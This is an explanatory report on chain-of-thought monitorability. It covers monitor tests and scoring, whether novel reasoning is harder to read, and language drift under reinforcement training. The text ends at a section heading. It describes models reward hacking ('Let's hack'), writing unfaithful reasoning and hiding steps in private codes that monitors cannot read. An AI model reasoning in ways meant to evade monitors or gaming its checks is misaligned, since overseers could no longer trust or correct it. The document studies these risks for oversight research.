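# Is AI reasoning easier to monitor when it follows familiar procedures than when it is novel?

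## The question and how monitorability is measured

Many current language models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes pages of them, before they answer or act. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT). In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor (usually another AI model, but sometimes a person) oversees the reasoning model by reading its CoT for signs that it has made a mistake, cheated on a task or planned something its users would not want. AI companies, outside testers and governments already use AI monitors this way during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

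The method depends on the CoT being useful to a monitor, which may vary with the kind of reasoning. A model solving a quadratic equation can describe its steps in the language of thousands of textbooks, but a model that finds a new method has no established wording for it. If that makes the CoT harder to read, oversight will be weakest when models do their most original work.

### How a model learns to write its reasoning

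Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives a passage from a web page, book or program and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the passage more probable. A very large number of these adjustments produces the base model. People wrote most of its training text, so its output reads much like human writing.

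Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known result, and writes a CoT and an answer, usually many times. The program grades only the answer, not the reasoning. In the simplest version, it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm makes the token sequences of successful attempts more probable.

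Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this in a formula. Call the problem *x*, the CoT *z*, the answer *y* and the model π. The model's probability of answering correctly is

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*z* π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*),

and RLVR pushes up the average of this quantity over all the training problems. The sum runs over every CoT the model could write, and nothing in it depends on how a CoT reads. One attempt may contain the sentence "twelve twelves are 144" and another a string of private abbreviations; if both end in 144, both earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, is different. There the training target is the probability of the example's reasoning and answer together, π(*z*, *y* | *x*), so a model that departs from the wording of the examples pays for it.

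Although RLVR leaves a model free to change how it words its reasoning, it does not necessarily push the model to do so. A model starts RLVR with its base model's habits, and where those habits already produce correct answers, training reinforces them along with the ordinary wording.

The lack of grading also helps overseers. Training rewards a model's final answers for looking helpful and harmless, so there is reason not to take them at face value. A CoT that isn't rewarded for how it looks may contain what the answer leaves out, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based their case for monitoring on this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

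### The position paper of 2025

That paper, which appeared in July 2025, framed the current concern. Its authors came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several smaller research groups. They gave two reasons why a CoT might be monitorable. On hard enough tasks, a model may have to write its reasoning down to finish the work. On easier tasks, it may do so only out of habit. Monitoring had already worked in some cases, as models that exploited flaws in their training tasks had often said so in the CoT, with phrases such as "Let's hack". But the authors could not tell how much of this success came from need and how much from habit, which a model could lose more easily.

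The paper called the opportunity fragile and described several ways developers could lose it. One was to use more RLVR. Older training methods relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, while reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks that tie to human text. Developers might also grade the CoT directly, for example to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach the model to write reasoning that no longer matches what it does. Training on the final answers can indirectly have a similar effect, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the CoT. Finally, new designs might let models reason in their internal numerical states, without words. The paper recommended that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each new model, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release.

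Later assessments have been more pessimistic. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeated the warning that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor CoT. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecast that models would be harder to monitor through their CoT as they became more intelligent. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

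### Four properties that can come apart

Writers define "monitorability" differently. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) applies it to the whole system, as how well overseers can tell what an AI is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses it for how faithfully and informatively the CoT reflects the model's internal computation. A narrower definition fits the actual tests best, namely how accurately a monitor can tell a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown.

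Three other terms describe the written reasoning itself. Legibility is whether a reader can follow it. Coverage is whether it contains everything a reader would need to reach the same answer. Faithfulness is whether it reports the computation that produced the answer.

An invented case shows how these differ. A user asks a model how many days there are from 3 March to 20 May, and someone has left a note in the prompt giving the answer as 78. The model counts, checks its result against the note, and writes:

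> After 3 March, 28 days of March remain. April has 30 and May adds 20. 28 + 30 + 20 = 78. The note gives 78 as well, so I'll answer 78.

The monitor's task is to tell whether the model took the note into account. The model did, the text shows that it did, and all four properties hold.

If the model writes the same steps in a private code, with invented syllables for the words and numbers, its reasoning is no longer legible. But a monitor that has worked out the code will still find every step present and truthfully reported, including the glance at the note.

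Or suppose the model never counted. It saw this pair of dates in training, and it truthfully writes that it remembers the answer as 78 and that the note gives the same number. That statement is easy to read and gives the monitor its answer, but it lacks coverage, because a reader can't get from it to 78 without doing the count themselves.

The original text would be unfaithful if the model had taken 78 straight from the note and made up the count afterwards to match. It would still be clear and complete, and a monitor that reported the note's involvement would still be right, but the count would not have produced the answer.

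Monitorability can fail even when nothing is wrong with the text. Suppose the monitor reads the original, honest run but is asked whether the model would have stuck to 78 if the note had given 79. Nothing in the CoT answers that question. A monitorability figure therefore depends on the model, the monitor and the question. Xiong and colleagues want it to describe the model alone, but any number they report still comes from a particular monitor.

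Much of the early research studied faithfulness, which is whether a chain of thought (CoT) reflects the model's internal computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) turn away from faithfulness because nobody can yet interpret that computation well enough to check a CoT against it. However, researchers can often establish whether a monitor gave the right answer.

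### Three types of test and one score

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), sorted such tests into three types and released many of them for others to use. (Their results brought out the length of the reasoning as an important factor.)

In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, usually by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. If the model gives that answer much more often with the hint, the hint must have caused some of those answers. The monitor has to tell from the CoT whether the hint played a part.

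*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the target as counterfactual, meaning that an outcome counts as caused by the intervention if it occurs with the intervention and would not have occurred without it. No one can observe this for a single answer. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. At least about 60 of those 80 answers depend on the hint, but we cannot tell which. Guan and colleagues therefore score the monitor on all the runs of a problem together. In this example, a monitor that flags at least 60 of the 80 hinted answers gets full marks for detection, whichever ones it flags.

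Researchers also have to discard problems on which the hint made little difference. This can distort the result if they use the same responses to choose the problems and to score them, because some of the problems they keep will be ones where chance exaggerated the hint's effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model of that name, describes sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt and using separate responses for choosing and scoring.

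A process test uses problems that are assumed to have only a few routes to the solution, all of them known. A model that answers correctly must then have taken one of these routes, and the monitor has to find its steps in the CoT. Every run that counts is a positive case, so the test measures the monitor's detection rate but not its false alarm rate. The list of routes also has to be complete. If a model invents a valid method that is not on the list, the run can count as a monitoring failure even if the CoT explains the method in full. Inventive reasoning could therefore score low only because the list is incomplete.

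In an outcome-property test, the model's actions or output reveal the property, and the monitor has to detect it from the CoT. One version gives the model a programming task with requirements it can't meet without cheating, so any program that passes is labeled as cheating. This type of test is the closest of the three to what overseers care about, but if the task can be solved honestly after all, honest solutions are labeled as cheating too.

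The common score is g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues define as the true positive rate times the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property being monitored, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates (here about 0.85), which the score squares. For intervention tests, researchers adapt both rates to account for what they don't know about causes.

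Multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate stops a monitor from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, even though it would be right 99% of the time if only one run in a hundred involved cheating. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.25, which is a better baseline than zero.

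An overseer cannot tell from the score alone how far to trust an alarm. Suppose the monitor that scored 0.72 reads 1,000 runs, of which 10 involve cheating. It catches 8 of them and also flags 99 of the 990 honest runs, so fewer than one alarm in thirteen is real. Whether that matters depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again.

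### Grading the text itself

Tests of this kind take a lot of computation, and a low score does not show whether the wording or the content was at fault. Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a check that takes less computation and covers two components, legibility and coverage. A language model reads a problem, a CoT and the answer, and grades the CoT from 0 to 4 on each component independently. Legibility is judged for a typical person reading in the language of the prompt without aids. For full coverage, that person must be able to reach the answer by following the steps, without substantial further reasoning.

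The grader's instructions include worked examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, which show that unusual wording lowers the legibility grade by design. A CoT that names the Pythagorean theorem and works through to 5 gets 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A bare statement that the model must compute the square root of 25 is perfectly legible but gets 2 for coverage, because it omits the steps that lead to 25. A CoT in which the numbers appear as shapes in the clouds and a bird sings about 5 gets 2 for both, partly because a reader cannot easily tell that the model is doing mathematics.

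Neither grade measures whether the CoT is faithful, or even whether it agrees with the answer. A CoT that correctly derives 5, then rejects it based on a made-up "law of triangles", still gets full marks if the final answer is 5.

Emmons and colleagues tested the grader on CoTs they had deliberately damaged. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in a fictional language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed steps, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high. They then graded five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. They counted only correct answers, to avoid mistaking a model's confusion about a problem for an unclear CoT. The table gives the average grades as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and then with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

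| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

With the larger grader, no CoT scored below 2 for legibility. Coverage sometimes lapsed because Qwen3 seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, or claimed to recall a textbook result without explaining it.

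These grades are high, but the models were from 2025 and were not trying to hide anything. The benchmarks were also difficult but not necessarily novel, since standard methods can solve some competition problems that most people can't. The grades also depend on the grader, and Qwen3's legibility score was almost four points lower with the smaller one. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on the grades, because a model may learn to earn good grades without becoming any easier to oversee.

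### The argument in five premises

A familiar procedure is a sequence of steps of a kind that was common in a model's training data. Reasoning is novel if the model could not have copied its method, concepts or wording from that data. Reasoning can be novel in one of these ways without the others. For example, the private code for counting days uses new words for an old method, while a new proof may be written in plain English.

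The argument that familiar procedures are easier to monitor runs as follows.

1. Stepwise reasoning in current models mostly reuses procedures from training.
2. Reused procedures come out in wording that readers already know, because the model learned the steps and the words together.
3. Such wording tells a monitor what it needs in order to detect errors and misconduct.
4. Novel reasoning departs from that wording.
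5. Holding novel reasoning to familiar wording costs capability: the model solves fewer problems than it would if it could write as it liked.

Premises 1 to 3 would explain why monitoring has worked as well as it has. Premise 4 would limit that success to reasoning that follows familiar procedures, and premise 5 would mean that developers could extend it only by giving something up. Sullivan and Koller defend a version of premise 4 with experiments and a version of premise 5 with a mathematical proof.

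The premises also concern different properties. Premises 2 and 4 are about wording, so they mainly concern legibility. Premise 3 involves more than legibility, because a monitor that can follow every sentence may still need the text to be complete and, for many questions, true to what the model did.

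## What makes reasoning familiar or novel

The first premise was that current models mostly reuse procedures from training when they reason step by step. Testing this requires distinguishing between new methods, new concepts and new wording, and separating all three from the mere newness of a problem.

Reasoning can be familiar even when the problem is new. The multiplication 48,271 × 9,306 has probably never appeared in any model's training data, but a model that works through it digit by digit, as schoolchildren do, is using a familiar method with familiar concepts and wording.

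In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in Moscow, found a new way to multiply. The school method multiplies two two-digit numbers with four smaller multiplications, and his needs only three. For 23 × 14, these three are 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12 and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. Subtracting 2 and 12 from 25 leaves 11, and the product is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. Nobody had published this method before, but anyone who can multiply can check it in a minute.

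Reasoning is harder to follow when it uses new concepts. In 1831 Évariste Galois sent the French Academy a paper on when an equation can be solved by a formula. The question was old and the paper was in French, but the argument relied on the concept mathematicians now call a group, and the referee could not follow it.

| Example | Problem | Method | Concepts | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,271 × 9,306 by the school method | new | old | old | old |
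| Karatsuba's multiplication | old | new | old | old |
| Galois on equations | old | new | new | mostly old |
| Counting days in a private code | old | old | old | new |

Some reasoning is partly familiar and partly novel. Applying a known technique in a field where nobody has used it combines familiar steps with a new decision to use them there. A monitor that recognizes the technique can follow the steps but may miss the reason for using it.

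Difficulty is different from novelty. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers by hand is long and error-prone, but every step is familiar. Karatsuba's shortcut for multiplying large numbers is easy, yet it was unknown until 1960. We can therefore learn about novelty from an experiment comparing easy and hard problems only if the hard ones also require unfamiliar reasoning.

It is also hard to check whether a model's reasoning is novel, because training data runs to trillions of tokens and most developers keep it private. People instead compare the reasoning with the published literature they know, and they can miss an obscure source that the model learned from.

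### Tracing answers back to training documents

The foundational evidence for reuse comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They studied two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is tallest, and 40 that needed reasoning. On the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated slopes.

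The ideal way to find out whether a document shaped an answer is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions instead, which estimate the effect from the finished model. The influence of a document *x* on an answer is roughly

I(*x*) = −∇*f* · H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*).

L(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L(*x*) shows how the error changes with each parameter. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against this gradient. H⁻¹ adjusts the size of the move, because the rest of the training data constrains some parameters more than others. ∇*f* converts the move into a change in *f*, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer, including any written steps. An influence of 1 means that the document raised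 *f* by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

Even with this shortcut, scoring every training document for one question would take about as much computation as the original training, so Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, they removed the documents with the highest estimated influence and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

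If a model reuses a procedure, a document that helps with one slope question should help with others, whatever the numbers. Ruis and colleagues found that in three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type. This correlation was absent for most factual questions and for pairs of questions from different reasoning tasks. It was also mostly absent for questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, so similar phrasing cannot explain the result. They attribute some of the correlation to how the steps were formatted and most of it to the procedure.

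They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared in less influential documents, so the reasoning results were not due to answers missing from the sample.

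The influential documents contained methods for solving the problems. For the slope questions, documents showing how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One of them was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. Code was heavily overrepresented in general, and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

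The prominence of code complicates the second premise, that a model learns the steps and the words together. A model can learn the slope formula partly from JavaScript and still write its solution in English. The procedure and the wording may come from different documents, so one could become unfamiliar while the other stays familiar.

The study sampled only a small part of the training data, so the models may really depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for such elementary arithmetic, given how relevant the top documents were. They also ignored the influence of later fine-tuning. The choice of tasks is a larger problem. All three were simple mathematics, and the researchers picked them because the models already got at least 80% right. Reuse was most likely to appear in such tasks, and finding it there is weak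 evidence about what a model does when no standard procedure fits.

### Thirty-two million subroutines

Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, gave models procedures from earlier reasoning and measured whether these helped on harder problems.

They started with a public collection of CoTs on mathematics, science and programming. A language model divided each CoT into about ten subquestions and wrote a short procedure, or "subroutine", for answering each subquestion, leaving out the particular calculations and false starts. This produced about 32 million subquestion-subroutine pairs.

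When the researchers gave a reasoning model a new problem, they began its CoT with a sentence that led it to describe a similar, more basic problem. A search program looked for stored subquestions that matched the description, and the researchers inserted the matching subroutines into separate attempts, from which the model continued reasoning. They kept mostly the shorter attempts, since long CoTs often indicate that a model is unsure.

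With the supplied subroutines, accuracy across three models and six benchmarks was 19.5% higher, in relative terms, than when the models worked unaided. Part of that gain came from making 30 attempts and selecting among them with a preference for short ones. Compared with a baseline that had the same number of attempts and the same preference, the subroutines added 8.9%. Accuracy was higher with the subroutines in 34 of 36 comparisons with this baseline. It was lower in the other two, both of which tested the largest model on graduate-level science questions, where the subroutines made little difference.

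These gains show that procedures from old problems help with new ones, even difficult ones. Subroutines from programming CoTs helped with mathematics more than those from mathematical CoTs did, perhaps because both fields use habits such as breaking a problem into cases and checking the result. But a model that benefits from a supplied procedure may not have been reusing procedures before it was given one. The collection also covered the same fields as the tests, and Wu and colleagues did not measure which of its 32 million entries mattered.

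The way Wu and colleagues built the collection is indirect evidence that its source CoTs were legible. One model had to read another's reasoning and restate the steps well enough for a third to use them. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter reader with an 8-billion-parameter one barely changed average accuracy, from 0.449 to 0.448. If the reader had been supplying missing steps from its own knowledge, the weaker one should have produced worse subroutines.

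### Sharpening or discovery

Ruis and colleagues traced influence only to the text-prediction stage of training, but reasoning models also go through RLVR. RLVR may mostly sharpen behaviour, making the model do more often what its base model could already do. It may also lead to discovery, where the model learns to solve problems its base model could not. Sharpening would support the first premise, since the base model could already have produced the successful reasoning.

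Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on one attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose *p* is 1% and RLVR raises it to 60%. The base model already had about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so training made an existing ability more reliable, though a user who asks only once will think the model has learned something new. If the base model never succeeds however often it tries, training appears to have produced a new ability.

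No number of attempts cleanly separates the problems a base model can solve from those it can't. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries can solve it in principle, but 256 attempts will almost never show this. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

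In 2025 the test led to a dispute. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with RLVR to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose. This evidence suggests that RLVR made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

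Wen and colleagues replied the same year, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some tasks that its base model failed however many attempts it had.

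These results are compatible if sharpening dominates in short training on familiar mathematics, and discovery becomes possible with longer training on tasks that the base model does badly. Sullivan and Koller's work on language drift covers the second kind of task. Discovery is slow because when every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The model has to learn from easier problems first, or succeed once by luck.

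The dispute also does not quite address the premise. A base model may arrange known steps in an order that appears nowhere in its training data, so not everything it can already do is copied. Discovery may need only a longer chain of familiar steps. Someone has to look at a solution to tell whether it uses a new method.

### The unit distance problem

Two mathematical results from 2026 allow this because mathematicians analyzed both in detail within days or weeks. The results also go well beyond the tasks in the studies of reuse.

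In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has at most four neighbours at that distance. A finer grid can give more. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in the unit grid can have 16 others at distance √65, counting both orders and all the signs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

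An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), there is a fixed ε greater than 0 and a sequence of ever larger point sets with at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances. The original proof gave no value for ε, but a summary page, *OpenAI Disproves the Unit Distance Conjecture*, puts the number of unit distances above *n*^1.014. The excess in the exponent is small, but it doesn't shrink as *n* grows, whereas Erdős's conjecture required it to.

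The construction uses an infinite tower of number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Each field is built on the last in a tightly controlled way. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians examined the proof and traced its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to Golod and Shafarevich and to two later groups of number theorists. The new part was applying these existing ideas to distances between points in a plane.

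People could follow the finished argument. The nine mathematicians verified and shortened it, according to the news site The Decoder, and Alon and colleagues fit the proof and an overview into about four pages. But a readable proof is much weaker evidence that a monitor could have followed the search for it. Experts who rewrite a proof remove whatever they found confusing, while a monitor would have had to read the model's CoT as it was. The monitor would also have had to recognise algebraic number theory in a problem about points on a plane before anyone knew that the approach would work.

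### The Jacobian conjecture

The finished argument and the search for it are more clearly separate in the second case. A polynomial map takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) and returns another point, whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, because points close together never land on the same spot. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

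On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For example, the third coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had verified the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

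Checking that the map is correct does not explain why it works. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that one can confirm the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, showed how strange the bare formula looks. Making the determinant constant for a map of this size means satisfying well over a thousand equations, with at most 120 coefficients to adjust in each of the map's three polynomials. Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

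An explanation soon followed, and it uses standard algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. The same cubic therefore comes from three different pairs, which is why the map merges three points. A further condition keeps nearby pairs from merging by ensuring that the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root.

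The remaining step is to cut the set of pairs down to three dimensions so that it becomes ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirmed by calculation that a suitable cut does this, but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) provided a general criterion that covers this case without choosing coordinates. According to the paper, Andy Jiang, who had also used AI, gave the first geometric explanation a day after the announcement.

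Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that understanding something means being able to regenerate it from the idea. By that standard, people soon understood much of the construction. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended it to every higher dimension, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs.

The most useful reconstruction for judging novelty is *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026). Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had got the example and set out to find it without AI. The reconstruction starts from the fact that if a polynomial map is reversible, none of its coordinates can be a product of two simpler polynomials. A map with a constant nonzero determinant and a coordinate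 that does factor is therefore a counterexample.

Van den Essen chose *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one coordinate of the map and looked for two more. The simplest guess was that both contain *z* only to the first power. The determinant is then a quadratic in *z*, so the *z*² and *z* terms must be zero and the remaining term must be constant. Van den Essen solved these conditions in turn, took the simplest option wherever there was a choice, and arrived at a map with determinant −1/9. It is Alpöge's map with the coordinates rescaled.

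Each step uses calculus and algebra that an undergraduate could follow, but that doesn't mean the method was obvious. Van den Essen already had Alpöge's formula, and chose the starting polynomial after a former student pointed out that the formula's third coordinate factors. Van den Essen says that beforehand, extending that kind of polynomial to a counterexample would have seemed too much to hope for. In hindsight, a solution can look like a familiar procedure even if nobody knew which procedure to follow.

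No one published Claude Fable 5's CoT, so it is unknown whether the model took a route like this. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the Hacker News user SonOfLilit tried to recreate a CoT. One copy of the model saw the answer and wrote hints, and a second copy tried to find the map from the hints alone. The second copy succeeded after several rounds of changes to the hints. This shows a route the model can take with help from someone who knows the answer, but not necessarily the one it took. Another user, j2kun, passed on a suggestion that the starting point was an earlier example by the mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin, which uses ratios of polynomials. Nobody has confirmed this, and the model would still have had to get from that example to the counterexample.

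Whether a monitor needs to see the search or only the result depends on the question. A monitor can check whether the map is a counterexample from the map alone, but it needs the record of the search to find out whether the model adapted someone else's example or what else it tried, however clear the finished mathematics is.

The two results fit the first premise better than their fame suggests. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture combined known ideas in a new setting, and people could restate the Jacobian counterexample in known terms. But this is evidence about the ideas in the answers, and the premise is about the reasoning that produced them. For the Jacobian result, that reasoning is not public.

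### Alien reasoning

In both cases, people had the concepts they needed to understand the finished result. A model might one day use concepts that people lack. Julian Schulz calls this alien reasoning in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), building on an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Schulz compares reading it to a layperson reading a proof in a very abstract field. The individual words may be familiar, but the reader needs a great deal more knowledge to understand what they mean together, and no straightforward translation exists.

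Schulz distinguishes alien reasoning from language drift, in which a model develops its own way of writing. A translator could in principle undo drift by replacing the odd words with ordinary ones. Alien reasoning may involve concepts that have no ordinary words, so writing it in standard English would not help much. A monitor that checks only for strange vocabulary could fail to flag it.

In October 2025 Schulz wrote that models had not been shown to encode their reasoning in any such way to a significant degree, unless instructed or trained to. The CoTs of OpenAI's o3 already contained some odd vocabulary, but that is closer to drift. Schulz expected alien reasoning only at very high levels of capability, where reasoning in ways people can understand would limit what a model can do.

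In 2026, models reached mathematical results that had eluded specialists for decades, which gives some reason to doubt that expectation. But the two cases above do not document alien reasoning, because number fields, cubic polynomials and determinants are all human concepts. Tao's missing geometric explanation would have shown why a calculation worked, but any reader could follow the calculation without it.

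To document a case of AI reasoning with a concept humans cannot learn, researchers would have to show that the baffling part of the CoT helped the model reach its answer, for example by removing it and showing that the model then fails. Otherwise the text might just be confused or meaningless. They would also have to show that competent readers could not learn the concept with time and help. Galois's referee, for example, lacked an idea that mathematicians now teach to undergraduates. These tests need the original CoT, which developers often withhold.

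## Language drift when models are trained on unfamiliar tasks

No one has documented a case of alien reasoning, but there are many examples of language drift. If drift arises mainly when a model has to learn something new, that supports premise 4 (novel reasoning departs from familiar wording). If models also write strangely during routine work, that counts against premise 2 (reused procedures use wording readers know).

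Researchers observed language drift before reasoning models existed. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, in which word meanings shifted as small language models learned, through reinforcement, to play games that involved describing things to each other. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. But it was still unclear when drift occurs, and whether rewarding correct answers is enough to allow it without limit.

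### Distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define drift using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ_*i* *P*(*i*) · ln(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)).

For each outcome *i*, the logarithm compares its probability under *P* with that under *Q*, and the sum weights the result by how often *i* occurs under *P*.

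Suppose people introduce the result of a sum with "The total is" half the time and "Altogether" the other half. A model that does the same has a divergence of 0 from human usage. If it writes "The total is" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51, and at 99% it is 1.61. As the probability of "Altogether" approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit.

The language drift of a model π is this divergence averaged over prompts *x*:

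LD(π) = E_*x* [ D( *P*_HL(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ].

*P*_HL is the human language distribution, which gives the probability that people would write the CoT *z* and the answer *y* in response to *x*. Nobody can compute it, but the proofs only require that it exists and stays fixed.

This definition does not quite match what overseers care about. The sum weights outcomes by how often people produce them, so it measures how improbable human text has become for the model, not how strange the model's own text is. A model that always writes "The total is" has infinite drift, even though its text is easy to read. A model that writes exactly like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most 0.69. So neither a high nor a low value establishes whether a CoT is legible.

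### What each kind of training allows

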